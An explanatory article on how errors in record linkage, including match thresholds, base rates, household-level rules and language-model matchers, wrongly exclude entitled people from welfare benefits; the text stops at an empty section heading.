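# How record-linkage errors cause wrongful exclusion from welfare benefits

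## What is record linkage, and how can its errors cost someone a benefit?

Record linkage means deciding which records in different databases belong to the same person. Deduplication is the same task inside a single database. Entity resolution is the general name for both, and the term is often used when discussing software that builds one profile of a person from many databases. According to Haque and Mengersen's *Improved assessment of the accuracy of record linkage* (2020), the geneticist Howard Newcombe and his collaborators introduced the basic ideas in 1959, and Fellegi and Sunter gave them a theoretical foundation ten years later. Hospitals, statistical offices and banks now link records routinely.

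Welfare agencies also link records, and they use the links as evidence. An agency can decide a claim based on a link between the applicant and a death record, a car registration or a payslip before any official has met the applicant. If the link joins records of two different people, or if the system misses a link that should exist, the agency may refuse, suspend or stop a benefit for someone entitled to it. This is called wrongful exclusion. The opposite error, wrongful inclusion, is paying someone who is not entitled.

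### Why agencies match records

Agencies match records partly to avoid paying the same person twice. In the United States, SNAP, the federal food-aid programme, is introducing a national check for people who claim in more than one state. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reports the food agency's estimate that the check would cut benefit payments by about $93 million a year. For Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, KFF's *Health Provisions in the 2025 Federal Budget Reconciliation Law* cites a Congressional Budget Office forecast that a similar check will reduce federal spending by $17 billion over ten years without changing the number of uninsured people. That forecast is reasonable if everyone the check removes really has cover in a second state, but anyone removed because the check confused them with somebody else could be left uninsured.

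Matching can also help claimants. When an agency finds proof of someone's earnings in data it already holds, the claimant doesn't have to find payslips or return a form. A 2025 US law makes this the preferred way to check whether certain Medicaid recipients work. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, explained in *“Working Families Tax Cut” Legislation, Public Law 119-21* (2025) that states must, where possible, use reliable information available to them before asking the person for more.

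Linking records would be fairly easy if every database carried the same reliable number for each person. Scandinavian countries come close, with a single personal number that health services, courts, tax offices, schools and armed forces all use and that allows linkage with marginal error (Harron, Dibben and colleagues, *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research*, 2017). Britain has no equivalent. The tax and benefit departments use the National Insurance number, the health service in England uses the NHS number, and education data do not reliably carry either. Numbers can also be entered incorrectly. The Georgia Division of Family and Children Services' food-aid manual (*National Accuracy Clearinghouse (NAC)*, 2026) gives a mistyped Social Security number as one possible cause of an invalid match. Where a shared number is missing or doubtful, agencies use names, birth dates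 and addresses instead.

### Why two records of one person rarely agree

Many differences between names are not mistakes. Christen and Schnell (2023), in *Thirty-three myths and misconceptions about population data*, note that Gail, Gayle and Gale are all correct spellings, so proofreading can't remove the differences. The order of names varies between cultures, transliteration into the Roman alphabet is ambiguous, and clerks can easily put a name like Thomas or Paul into the wrong field. Harron and colleagues found that in Brazil, one dataset may hold all five of a woman's names and another only her first and last. Amnesty International's 2024 technical explainer on welfare matching in India gives the example of "N Radha Murali Krishna" and "N Radha Muralee Krishna". Errors are also common when clerks take details over the phone or copy them from handwriting.

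Registration software often refuses an incomplete birth date, so a clerk who knows only the year will enter 1 January. If another database holds the person's real birthday, the two records will disagree. Strangers who were born in the same year and both received the default date will appear to share a birthday. Addresses change whenever people move, and an agency may hear about the move months later or never.

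Different people can also look alike on paper. Twins' records may differ only in the first name. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026), a study of matching on international sanctions lists, describes two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons who are both called Khalid Mehmood but have different fathers and different national ID numbers. An established matching program still gave the pair a match score of 0.98, close to the maximum. A match score is a number for how strongly two records appear to belong to the same person.

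### From two lists to one profile

Suppose a food-aid list contains Gayle Smith, born 4 March 1961, of St Marys, and a vehicle register contains "SMITH, GAIL, 04/03/61, Saint Marys". The two records may describe the same woman or two different women, and a matching system has to determine which.

Record linkage begins with data cleaning, which puts names in the same order, expands abbreviations and converts dates to a single format. Some of these conversions are guesses. "St" can stand for "Saint" or "Street", and 04/03/61 can mean 4 March or 3 April depending on who typed it. Many systems also reduce names to a code for their sound. Soundex, a common one for English, helps match spelling variants such as Gail, Gayle and Gale by coding them all as G400, but it gives Gill the same code. Harron and colleagues warn that heavy cleaning removes the differences that distinguish one person from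 another.

The next step is blocking, which means comparing only plausible pairs. Two lists of a million people each contain a trillion possible pairs. If the system compares only people with the same birth year, and the lists spread evenly over 80 years, 12.5 billion pairs remain. Kamat and Gutman (2024), in *Analysis of Linked Files*, explain that the system treats every pair outside a block as belonging to different people, so an error in the blocking field puts a record in the wrong block and can keep it from being compared with its true match. The system can't recover that pair later unless it runs another pass with a different blocking field, which is a standard remedy.

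The system then compares the surviving pairs field by field and can allow for partial agreement. On Matthew Jaro's measure, where 1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common, "Smith" and the typing error "Snith" score about 0.87. This step produces a pattern for each pair, such as surname identical, first name similar, birth date identical, town identical.

Classification uses the pattern to decide whether to link two records, and systems do this in one of two ways. Exact-rule ("deterministic") matching links records that agree on a fixed set of fields. English hospital statistics, for example, link a patient's admissions through three successive rules that combine NHS number, date of birth, sex and postcode. A rule that required identical first names would keep Gayle and Gail apart. Scored ("probabilistic") matching adds weight for each field that agrees, subtracts weight for each that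 disagrees, and links the pair if the total passes a match threshold. Some systems send uncertain pairs to clerical review, where a person inspects them. A scored system might well link Gayle and Gail. Amnesty International argues that exact rules would not work on Indian welfare data because the spelling varies too much, which is the usual argument for scoring.

The last step, clustering, groups linked records into one profile per person. If record A links to B, and B links to C, a simple clustering method puts all three together even when A and C have little in common. One wrong link can therefore combine two people's entire files. A merge can also cause related records to be merged. In the sanctions database that Smith and colleagues studied, when an analyst merges two records of a person, the system automatically merges the matching records of the offices that person held. About a third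 of the 755,540 pairs in their dataset came from these automatic merges.

### False matches and missed matches

A false match links records of two different people, and a missed match fails to link two records of the same person. Exact rules tend to produce missed matches, because a single typing error can prevent a link, but few false matches, because different people's records seldom agree on every detail. Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues (2015), in *Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm*, measured both kinds of error by applying the English hospital rules to children's intensive care records that had an independent patient identifier. They found a false match rate of 0.2% and a missed match rate of 4.1%, with postcodes a particular problem. They expected the rates to be higher in the national hospital data, where recording quality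 is lower.

Newer methods do much better on a difficult test. *Data linkage in medical research* (2022) recommends judging a linkage by the share of its links that are correct and the share of true pairs it finds, because pairs of different people vastly outnumber true pairs and most are easy to reject. The F1 score combines both measures. On the sanctions data, Smith and colleagues report an F1 of 91.3% for the older scoring program and 99.0% for GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. The older program found 99.4% of the true pairs, but more than 15% of its links were false.

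These figures should be applied to welfare with care. Declaring every pair in the dataset a match would already score 87.0%, and the automatically merged pairs, which are all true matches, raise every method's result. The language models also had difficulty with names written in two different scripts, which benefit offices handle daily in countries that use several. Still, 99.0% is a large improvement, and Smith and colleagues conclude that comparing pairs is nearly as accurate as it can get in practice. They suggest focusing now on blocking, clustering and the review of uncertain cases.

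### What the agency is looking for

Whether either error costs someone a benefit depends on what the agency uses the link for. The table shows the three main uses, with invented claimants.

| The agency searches for | Claimant | Error that excludes the claimant | Effect of the opposite error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A duplicate claim | Rosa Lima applies for food aid. The system links her to the existing claim of her twin sister, Rita. | False match | A person who claims twice goes unnoticed. |
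| A disqualifying fact, such as a car or a death | Gayle Smith has no car. The system links her to Gail Smith, who does. | False match | A car owner keeps the benefit. |
| Proof that the claimant exists or qualifies | Nadia Haddad works 25 hours a week. Her employer's payroll has "Nadya Hadad", and the system finds no proof of work. | Missed match | A person who does not work gets credit for a stranger's hours. |

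False matches wrongly exclude claimants when an agency is searching for duplicates or disqualifying facts, while missed matches do so when it is searching for proof of eligibility. An agency therefore can't protect people simply by making its matching stricter. If it requires closer agreement between records, it will wrongly link fewer claimants to a stranger's car, but it will also fail to link more claimants to their own payslips.

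A state may use the same payroll database to check whether a woman works enough hours to keep her Medicaid and whether she earns too much to qualify. She could wrongly lose coverage if the state misses her record when checking her hours, or if it falsely matches her to a better-paid namesake when checking her income.

The common phrase "false positive" is confusing here because it has two meanings. Linkage researchers generally use it for a false match. Amnesty International, writing about fraud detection, uses it for a legitimate application that a system marks as fraudulent or duplicate. The two meanings coincide when a system searches for duplicates, but they differ when it searches for proof to support a claim, because the error that wrongly rejects the claimant is then a missed match, which a linkage researcher would call a false negative.

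The US law of 2025 includes all three searches. By October 2029, CMS must set up a system that identifies people enrolled in Medicaid in more than one state, using Social Security numbers and other details that states will send at least monthly. A state that receives a match must check whether the person lives there. From January 2027, states must also check their enrollees at least quarterly against the Social Security Administration's Death Master File. They must treat the file as factual and, after giving notice and the chance of a hearing, remove anyone it lists as dead without asking the household for further information. If the file wrongly lists a living person as dead, the state must restore that person's cover immediately and backdate it.

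Under the law's work requirement, certain adults must show 80 hours a month of work or community service, or at least half-time education, among other options. If the state can't verify this from its data, it sends a notice and the person has 30 days to respond. CMS gave 1 January 2027 as the starting date, although *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over timing of new work requirements* (PBS News, 2026) reported at the end of November that states had an option to delay. Nebraska started early, and *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid* (Galewitz, 2026) reported that people there were losing cover over documents rather than a lack of work.

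A search for proof can fail because of a missed match or because the record never existed. Volunteering, for instance, may leave no record in any state database. *Biases arising from linked administrative data for epidemiological research* (Shaw, Harron and colleagues, 2022) describes the same ambiguity in Brazil, where researchers linked a register of live births to a database covering more than half the population. The share of successful links rose from 39.4% to 80.2% between 2001 and 2015. Every infant should have had a birth record, so each remaining failure was either a missed match or an unregistered birth. The two look the same from the outside, so a claimant notified that the agency found no proof may be unable to tell which happened.

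### When the link is not to blame

A system can link every record correctly and still exclude people who are entitled to a benefit.

The source record may be wrong. In the Indian state of Haryana, The Reporters' Collective, a group of investigative journalists, found that the government's family database wrongly listed thousands of people as dead, and that they lost their pensions. Better matching would not have helped a pensioner whose own record contained a false death. But a bad record can itself result from an earlier bad link. Gilbert, Lafferty and colleagues (2017) note in *GUILD*, their guidelines on documenting linked data, that many source databases are already the product of internal linkage, and that errors made there compound later ones. If a registry merges the records of two men and one of them dies, the survivor's record will show a death, and any agency that correctly links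 him to that record will import the mistake.

A record that was once accurate can also be out of date. Christen and Schnell cite Germany's social security database, which records a person's education when their record is created but does not regularly update it, so highly trained professionals can appear to have little schooling. Georgia's food-aid manual mentions a similar problem with benefits, where another state's upload may still include someone who has left the programme there. The record is linked to the right person, who did claim in that state, but the claim has ended.

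Finally, an agency can draw a wrong conclusion from a correct link to an accurate record. Christen and Schnell describe three records that all belong to one person but show different salaries. Someone has to choose whether the merged profile will show the average, the median, the highest, the lowest or the latest. If the monthly figures are 900, 1,100 and 1,900 and the income limit for a benefit is 1,200, the person is eligible based on the median of 1,100 but not the average of 1,300.

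These causes need different repairs. A more accurate matcher would not help a living pensioner listed in a death register, who needs the registry to correct its entry, or a worker whose three salaries were averaged. The different causes also make the harm harder to measure. An agency can truthfully report a tiny false match rate while errors in its source data exclude thousands of people, and a count of wrongly stopped benefits will overstate linkage error if it includes those stopped because of stale or false records.

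### How one false match can remove a whole household

Many benefits go to whole families, so a fact about one member can disqualify everyone. According to the Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), a family in the Indian state of Telangana is not eligible for subsidised food if it has a four-wheeled vehicle or if any member has a regular job or owns a business such as a shop. When Samagra Vedika, the state's entity resolution system, wrongly matched a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali to a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali, the rickshaw puller and his wife both lost their subsidised food.

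When a disqualifying match for one person ends the benefit for the whole household, larger households face a higher risk of wrongful exclusion. Let *p* be the chance that a search for disqualifying facts falsely matches any one person, and *n* the number of people in the household. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one member is falsely matched is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at 0.5%, the risk is 0.5% for a person living alone, about 2.5% for a household of five, and about 3.9% for a household of eight. In a population of five-person families, about 2.5% of people would therefore be wrongly excluded, about five times the share if each person were assessed separately. Independence is a simplification, because relatives often share a surname and an address. False matches may therefore cluster in the same families, which would lower the figure somewhat.

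Grouping people into families can also introduce errors. If software infers households from a shared address and surname, one bad link may add a stranger to a family and cause the family to fail an eligibility test because of the stranger's job or car.

How much aid a household loses because of a wrong match depends on the rules for handling matches. Georgia's manual treats most matches as unverified, and the household can resolve one with a lease, a utility bill or similar evidence. If the household doesn't answer and staff can't resolve the match by other means, the outcome depends on the type of case. For a new application, the manual tells staff to deny the application or close the case. When a family already on food aid comes up for recertification, staff close the whole case if the match concerns the primary individual, but if it concerns anyone else, they exclude only that person and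 recertify the others. When a family asks to add a member, staff deny only the newcomer. So if a mistyped Social Security number causes a match and the family doesn't answer the notice, it can lose one member's share of its food aid or all of it, depending on whose number it was.

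## How does the match threshold decide who is wrongly linked?

Scored matching requires decisions about how much each field should count and how high to set the match threshold. Statisticians have had a standard method for weighting the fields since 1969. Setting the threshold also requires someone to judge, on non-statistical grounds, which mistakes are worse.

### The Fellegi–Sunter model

The standard method comes from two statisticians at Canada's Dominion Bureau of Statistics. Fellegi and Sunter, in *Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), divide all possible pairs of records into matched pairs, where both records belong to one person, and unmatched pairs, where they belong to different people. The software can't observe which group a pair is in. It can only observe a pattern of agreement, written γ (gamma), such as "name agrees, birth year agrees, locality disagrees". The model attaches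 two probabilities to each pattern:

- *m*(γ) is the chance of seeing the pattern if the pair is matched.
- *u*(γ) is the chance of seeing it if the pair is unmatched.

*m* and *u* can also be defined for a single field, such as the name. If *m* for names is 0.90, two records of the same person agree on the name 90% of the time and differ otherwise because of typing errors and spelling variants. If *u* is 0.002, records of two different people agree on the name once in 500 comparisons. Agreement on the name is therefore 0.90 / 0.002 = 450 times as likely when the records belong to the same person as when they don't. This ratio, *m*/*u*, is called the likelihood ratio and measures how strongly the agreement points to a match.

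If the fields are independent, the likelihood ratio for a whole pattern is the product of the ratios for its fields. Software usually adds the logarithms of these ratios instead. *Simultaneous Record Linkage and Causal Inference With Propensity Score Subclassification* (Wortman and Reiter, 2018) describes a version in which a field that agrees adds log₂(*m*/*u*) to the score, and a field that disagrees adds log₂[(1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)], which is normally negative. Each extra point doubles the likelihood ratio. The table gives invented values for four fields that an agency might use to check whether a claimant owns a car.

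| Field | *m* | *u* | Ratio if it agrees | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.90 | 0.002 | 450 | +8.8 | −3.3 |
| Birth year | 0.95 | 0.015 | 63.3 | +6.0 | −4.3 |
| Locality | 0.80 | 0.05 | 16 | +4.0 | −2.2 |
| Father's name | 0.85 | 0.001 | 850 | +9.7 | −2.7 |

A different birth year counts heavily against a match because birth years don't change, while a different locality counts for less because people move. Fellegi and Sunter also showed that agreement on a rare name should carry more weight than agreement on a common one, and that a name missing from either record should add nothing.

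They proposed two ways to obtain *m* and *u*. An agency can calculate them from known name frequencies and error rates, or infer them from how often fields agree across the two files. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) reports that the most widely used packages today, fastLink and Splink, take the second approach. Both packages use expectation-maximization, a procedure that estimates which pairs match, recalculates *m* and *u* from that estimate, and repeats until the values stabilize. This avoids the need to label pairs by hand, but it also means the results may not have been checked against true matches.

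The model has two thresholds rather than one. The software links a pair if its ratio is above the upper threshold and rejects it if the ratio is below the lower one. Anything in between is a "possible link", which goes to clerical review. To place the thresholds, the agency picks two error levels in advance:

- μ is the share of unmatched pairs that it will tolerate linking by mistake, which is the sum of *u*(γ) over all the patterns it links.
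- λ is the share of matched pairs that it will tolerate rejecting by mistake, which is the sum of *m*(γ) over all the patterns it rejects.

The rule then ranks every possible pattern from the highest ratio to the lowest. It links pairs with the patterns at the top until the patterns' *u* values add up to μ, and rejects pairs with the patterns at the bottom until the patterns' *m* values add up to λ. Fellegi and Sunter proved that no other rule with the same error levels leaves fewer pairs undecided.

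They wanted few pairs in the middle because manual review is expensive, and they thought a linkage that left many there was "of doubtful utility". An agency can also eliminate the middle by accepting more errors and using a single threshold. Dasylva, Goussanou and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the probabilistic method of record linkage*, point out that this version applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about statistical tests. For any fixed rate of one type of error, the single-threshold rule gives the lowest possible rate of the other.

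Wortman and Reiter mention that a common shortcut is to keep the uncertain band but treat everything in it as a non-link. In a welfare office, this protects claimants when the office is searching for disqualifying facts but hurts them when it is searching for proof of eligibility.

### One claimant and a million car owners

Suppose a woman applies for food aid that car owners can't receive. The agency compares her record with those of 1,000,000 car owners, and there is a 2% chance that she is one of them. Before the software compares any fields, the chance that a given car owner's record is hers is 0.02 / 1,000,000, or 2 in 100 million.

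The software finds an owner who agrees with her on name, birth year and locality. The combined likelihood ratio is 450 × 63.3 × 16, or about 456,000, which sounds overwhelming. But Bayes' rule requires multiplying it by the starting odds:

456,000 × 0.00000002 ≈ 0.0091

Odds of 0.0091 to 1 are a probability of about 0.9%. The owner is almost certainly somebody else.

The probability that a stranger agrees with her on all three fields is 0.002 × 0.015 × 0.05, or 1.5 in a million, so the list should contain about 1.5 such strangers. The probability that her own record is on the list and agrees on all three fields is 0.02 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80, or about 0.014. Coincidental agreements therefore outnumber real ones by about 110 to 1.

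If the father's name also agrees, the odds rise 850-fold to about 7.75 to 1, and the probability rises to about 89%. The expected number of strangers whose details all agree falls from 1.5 to 0.0015.

The starting odds appear nowhere in Fellegi and Sunter's theorem. They explained that their error levels are conditional, meaning that each is a share of matched or of unmatched pairs, and that the result would change if the aim were to minimise the overall chance of a mistake. The practical consequence is that a score doesn't translate into a fixed probability. Agreement on the first three fields scores 18.8 however long the list is. With a million owners this means a 0.9% chance of a match, but with only 1,000 owners, and the same 2% chance that the claimant is among them, it would mean about 90%. (The next section follows what this does to the number of wrong flags across a whole population.)

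The probability of a match also depends on how common the claimant's name is. If one person in 100 shares the name, rather than one in 500, agreement on all four fields gives only a 61% chance that the records belong to the same person. Software that uses the same average weight for every name would still calculate 89%.

### What moves when the threshold moves

The next table shows the same search as the threshold drops one step at a time. Each row adds one pattern to those already linked in the rows above.

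| Pattern added | Score | Share of car-owning claimants correctly linked | Links to strangers per 100 claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four fields agree | 28.5 | 58% | 0.15 |
| Only locality disagrees | 22.3 | 73% | 3 |
| Only birth year disagrees | 18.2 | 76% | 13 |
| Only name disagrees | 16.4 | 82% | 88 |
| Only father's name disagrees | 16.1 | 92% | 238 |

Under the strictest rule, the agency misses 42% of car owners and almost never links a claimant to a stranger. Under the loosest rule, it misses only 8% but makes more than two false links per claimant. Kamat and Gutman note that the original model classifies each pair of records separately, so it often links one record to several others.

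The trade-off is unavoidable because two records can agree and disagree on the same fields whether they belong to one person or two. If a car owner has moved since registering her car, the registration differs from her current details only in locality. It also differs only in locality from the details of a stranger in another town who shares her name, birth year and father's name. Both pairs get the same score, so a threshold must accept both or reject both.

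More information can reduce both missed links and false links. If the agency had only the first three fields and required all of them to agree, it would find 68% of car owners and make about 150 false links per 100 claimants. With the father's name added and the threshold at 22, it finds 73% and makes three false links per 100 claimants.

The same trade-off appears in real data. Robach, van de Wiel and Hof (2026), in *FlexRL*, linked two rounds of an Italian household survey in one region, where they knew which 898 people had taken part in both. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.86 lowered the share of links that were false from 26% to 16%, but it also lowered the share of true pairs found from 33% to 26%. This was a hard test because the records had no names, only fields such as birth year, region of birth and occupation. A welfare agency would usually have more identifying information.

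The choice of linkage software mattered even more than the threshold. At the same default threshold of 0.5, fastLink made 1,317 links, of which 65% were false, while BRL made 182, of which 13% were false. If an agency discloses only that its threshold is 0.5, we can therefore infer very little about how many of its links are false.

### When the fields are not independent

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the fields are independent within each group. This means that an error in the name must not make an error in the address more likely among matched pairs, and a chance agreement on the name must not make one on the address more likely among unmatched pairs.

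Real populations often violate this assumption of independence. Dasylva and colleagues give the example of first and last names, which are related. In the car search, strangers who share a name, a birth year and a locality may well come from the same community, where the same names recur from one generation to the next. Suppose one in 100 of these strangers also has a father with the same name, compared with one in 1,000 strangers in general. Agreement on the father's name then multiplies the odds by 85 rather than 850, and the true probability of a match is 44%. Software that assumes independence will still calculate 89%, because it counts partly repeated evidence as new.

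Fellegi and Sunter warned that without independence the weights "would lose their probabilistic interpretations", but they believed that the linkage itself would be "quite robust" if the files held enough identifying information. That is plausible if the agency only needs to rank pairs, since a true pair can still score higher than a false one when both scores are inflated. It is much less reassuring if the agency sets its threshold as a probability and relies on that to stop benefits.

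In the Italian survey, the program's scores implied that 2% of its links were false at the threshold of 0.86, but 16% actually were. Robach and colleagues had expected a bias because occupation and sex are associated in the data. They had already merged employment status and branch of activity into a single occupation field. This is a sensible way to handle closely related fields, but it didn't remove every association.

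Errors in this direction seem to be common. *False Discovery Estimation in Record Linkage* (Robach, Hof and van de Wiel, 2025) cites several earlier studies in which programs overestimated the probability that their links were right. In a more extreme case, *CVPL* (2026) applied the Fellegi–Sunter method to privacy-protected data designed to preserve correlations between fields. The method linked 93% of records, but only 13% of the links were correct. Administrative files are not built that way, so a welfare agency shouldn't expect results this bad.

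Statisticians can add the dependencies to the model, but Dasylva and colleagues report that only a handful of studies in fifty years had done so successfully without labelled pairs. Such models can have more unknowns than the data can determine, however large the files are.

### What each mistake costs

Even with perfect match probabilities, an agency needs to compare the harm from false links with the harm from missed links to decide where to put the threshold. In *Model for Optimum Linkage of Records* (1968), published a year before Fellegi and Sunter's paper, Benjamin Tepping of the US Census Bureau proposed taking whichever action has the lowest expected loss, given the probability that a pair of records is a match.

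Let *p* be that probability. If the agency links the pair, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C(false match). If it doesn't link the pair, the expected cost is *p* × C(missed match). Linking is cheaper when

(1 − *p*) × C(false match) < *p* × C(missed match)

which rearranges to

*p* > C(false match) / [C(false match) + C(missed match)].

If a false match and a missed match are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, and the agency should link the claimant to the car owner whose record matches hers on all four fields, because the probability that they are the same person is 89%. If a false match is 20 times as harmful as a missed match, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95%, and the agency should not link them. For this pair, the decision changes when a false match is about 7.75 times as harmful as a missed one.

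On the score scale used above, a 95% threshold corresponds to 29.9 points, but agreement on all four fields earns only 28.5. So an agency that accepted the 20-to-1 ratio could not automatically link anyone in this search. It would need another identifying field or a person to review the case.

Whether 20 to 1 is reasonable depends on the harm each error does. A missed match here lets a car owner keep food aid, which costs the government the value of the aid. A false match takes food from a family that qualifies for it, and the family may go hungry or into debt before anyone corrects the error. But money paid to people who don't qualify is not available to those who do, and with a very high threshold, few ineligible recipients are found. Tepping acknowledged that estimates of the less tangible losses depend largely on judgement, but thought that even rough guesses were extremely useful.

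Any match threshold implies a ratio between the harm of a false match and the harm of a missed one, even if the agency never estimates it. A threshold of probability *t* makes sense only if a false match does *t*/(1 − *t*) times as much harm as a missed one, so a threshold of 80% implies a ratio of 4 to 1. *New Methods for Small Area Estimation with Linkage Uncertainty* (Briscolini, Di Consiglio and colleagues, 2017) describes linking a pair whenever the probability is at least one half as a "rather natural" strategy. That may be true for producing statistics, but in a search for disqualifying facts, the same rule treats a wrongly stopped benefit as no worse than a wrongly paid one. Claimants often can't find out which ratio applies to them. In Telangana, for example, Amnesty International could not get access to the proprietary matching software to examine how it works.

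The ratio reverses in a search for proof of eligibility, because there a missed match causes the wrongful exclusion. If wrongful exclusion is still considered 20 times as harmful as wrongful inclusion, the match threshold drops to a probability of 1/21, or about 5%. A state that searches one payroll database for both proof of work and excess income should therefore use two very different thresholds, even with the same software, records and judgment of how harmful exclusion is.

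Tepping allowed for the harm from errors to vary between types of record, in which case each type needs its own rule. This applies to benefits where one person's car disqualifies a whole household. A false match that takes food from five people does more damage than one that takes it from a person living alone, so matches for larger households should have to meet a higher threshold.

So far the agency has had only two options, to link or not to link. Tepping's example, which concerned magazine subscriptions, adds a third, to seek more information. A publisher's staff estimated that linking a new order to the wrong subscriber cost $6.01 and that missing a correct link cost $2.59. With only the first two options, the cost rule would set the threshold at 6.01 / (6.01 + 2.59), or 70%. Seeking more information cost between $0.41 and $1.13, depending on the provisional action and whether it proved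 right. With that option available, the cheapest course was to link outright above 92%, to reject outright below 19%, and in between to act provisionally while finding out more.

Cheaper checks therefore widen the range of match probabilities in which a computer should not make the final decision. For pairs with a probability between 64% and 92%, Tepping's rule was to treat the records as linked until more information was available. This is a minor nuisance for a magazine, but a welfare agency could suspend a family's food aid during the inquiry, which is one of the harms the check is meant to prevent.

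### Newer matchers need a threshold too

Machine-learned matchers and language models don't rely on hand-specified fields and weights, and they handle nicknames, misplaced fields and different scripts better. Dasanaike notes that a standard measure of text similarity scores "Robert" and "Roberta" at 0.97 out of 1, but "Robert" and "Bob" at only 0.50. A language model can use information about how people use these names. But it still produces a score or a yes-or-no answer, and somebody has to decide how much confidence to require before the agency acts.

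Some systems don't require a minimum match score by default. Dasanaike's EnsembleLink, which combines several pre-trained models, draws up a shortlist of candidates for each record and returns the best one. This works well if everyone being searched for is on the list being searched. In the car search, 98% of claimants own no car, so the best candidate for each of them is always someone else. EnsembleLink can apply a threshold that leaves such people unmatched, but its raw scores rank the candidates on a shortlist, and Dasanaike says they can be used as probabilities only after calibration on a small labelled sample.

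A matcher is calibrated if its confidence scores equal how often it is right. For example, about 90% of the pairs it scores at about 0.9 should be true matches. The cost rule depends on calibration, because a 95% threshold offers little protection against wrong links if pairs that score 0.95 are matches only 80% of the time.

Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching*, measured how closely confidence tracked accuracy in a matcher built on RoBERTa, a small language model, using records of products, publications, songs and companies. The average gap was small, from 0.4 to 5.5 percentage points depending on the dataset, and the matcher tended to be overconfident. Temperature scaling, which adjusts all the scores with a single number fitted to labelled pairs, cut the gap by up to 24%. It leaves the order of the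 scores unchanged, so it doesn't help the matcher tell people apart.

The matcher gave nearly every pair a score close to 0 or 1, so large gaps at other scores barely change the average. On the product data, the worst gap in any one score range was 93 percentage points. That figure is noisy because such ranges hold few pairs, but a claimant whose match is uncertain would fall in one of them.

Calibration can also drift as a profile gains records. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, asked language models whether a new record belonged to a French company, and showed them either one or sixteen verified records of that company. The threshold stayed at 0.5 throughout. With sixteen records, the rate at which six open models wrongly accepted similarly named companies rose by 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points. For Claude Sonnet 5, a commercial model from Anthropic, the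 false match rate rose from 0.5% to 24.5%. The models also found many more of the true records, but this was mostly because they had become more likely to accept a record, and their ability to tell true matches from false ones improved only slightly.

One wrong match then made others more likely. When Han and colleagues replaced one of four verified records with a record of the wrong company, the share of cases in which one model accepted a second record of that company rose from 31% to 55%. In Czech and Bulgarian data, where one record with a full address was usually enough to identify a company, larger profiles did not raise the false match rate, but a wrong record in the profile still nearly always made the models more likely to accept another record of that wrong company. A government that builds a single profile of each resident from many databases might face the same problem, although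 these were company records and the evidence for people is still missing.

Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably fix this, and made two of them worse. Choosing the threshold from labelled examples to reach a required precision (the share of links that are correct) did work. For five of the six models, this found 1.3 to 2.1 times as many true pairs as comparing each new record with only the first record in the profile, with no detectable loss of precision. But when profiles held eight or more records, one model gave 83% of its wrong answers a probability of at least 0.9999, so no practical probability threshold could separate them from the right ones. Han and colleagues recommend using the model's log-odds in such cases, because these still vary after the probabilities have rounded to 1.

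Asking a model to state its own confidence has a different weakness. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) found that, on general questions, self-reported scores take only a few values. Moving the threshold therefore tends to have either no effect or a large one, so an agency might be unable to set it at 95% even if it wanted to.

Developers may choose a threshold with a quick audit. *FIRME* (2026), a paper on a system for organising information about investors, tested thresholds of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 with a language model. Two people each checked 100 accepted matches at each threshold, and the developers chose 0.8 as a compromise between precision and the number of matches. This is a reasonable way to find false matches, but reviewers who see only accepted pairs can't find the missed ones. A welfare agency that used the same method to check a payroll search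 would not see the workers whose payslips it had failed to find.

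## Why can an accurate matching system flag so many of the wrong people?

Suppose an agency checks 1,000,000 claimants for anything that would disqualify them, such as a car or a second claim. Its system flags 95% of the people who really are disqualified and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. How often a flag is right depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all claimants who are disqualified.

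### When few claimants are disqualified

If the base rate is 1%, 10,000 of the one million claimants are disqualified, and the system flags 9,500 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 990,000 who qualify, or 9,900 people. The table compares this with a base rate of 0.1%.

| | 1% disqualified | 0.1% disqualified |
|---|---|---|
| Disqualified claimants | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Right flags | 9,500 | 950 |
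| Wrong flags | 9,900 | 9,990 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 51% | 91% |
| Share of all claimants classified correctly | 99.0% | 99.0% |

The system is "99% accurate" in both columns because that figure covers all million decisions, and in nearly all of them the system does not flag a person who qualifies. A system that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate in the first case and 99.9% accurate in the second.

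To work out how many flags are right, we need three numbers: the base rate *b*, the share *s* of disqualified people the system catches, and the share *f* of qualifying people it wrongly flags. Then

share of flags that are right = *bs* / [*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*].

With a base rate of 0.1%, raising *s*, the share of disqualified people the system catches, from 95% to 100% raises the share of correct flags only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Lowering *f*, the share of qualifying people it wrongly flags, helps much more. For 95% of flags to be correct, the system could wrongly flag only about one in 2,000 qualifying people at the 1% base rate, and one in 20,000 at the 0.1% base rate.

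In both cases, an entitled claimant has a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged. An agency could therefore say that its system leaves 99% of entitled claimants unflagged, a legal-aid office could say that nine in ten flags are wrong, and both would be right. The legal-aid office's figure is the relevant one for a caseworker deciding whether to stop a flagged claimant's benefit.

Base rates can also fall as an agency removes disqualified people from its list. Suppose the agency in the first case removes the 9,500 people it rightly flagged and clears everyone else. That leaves 500 disqualified people among 990,500. If the agency then runs a second check with the same error rates but against different records, it will rightly flag about 475 people and wrongly flag 9,900, so 95% of its flags will be wrong.

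### Why longer lists produce more coincidences

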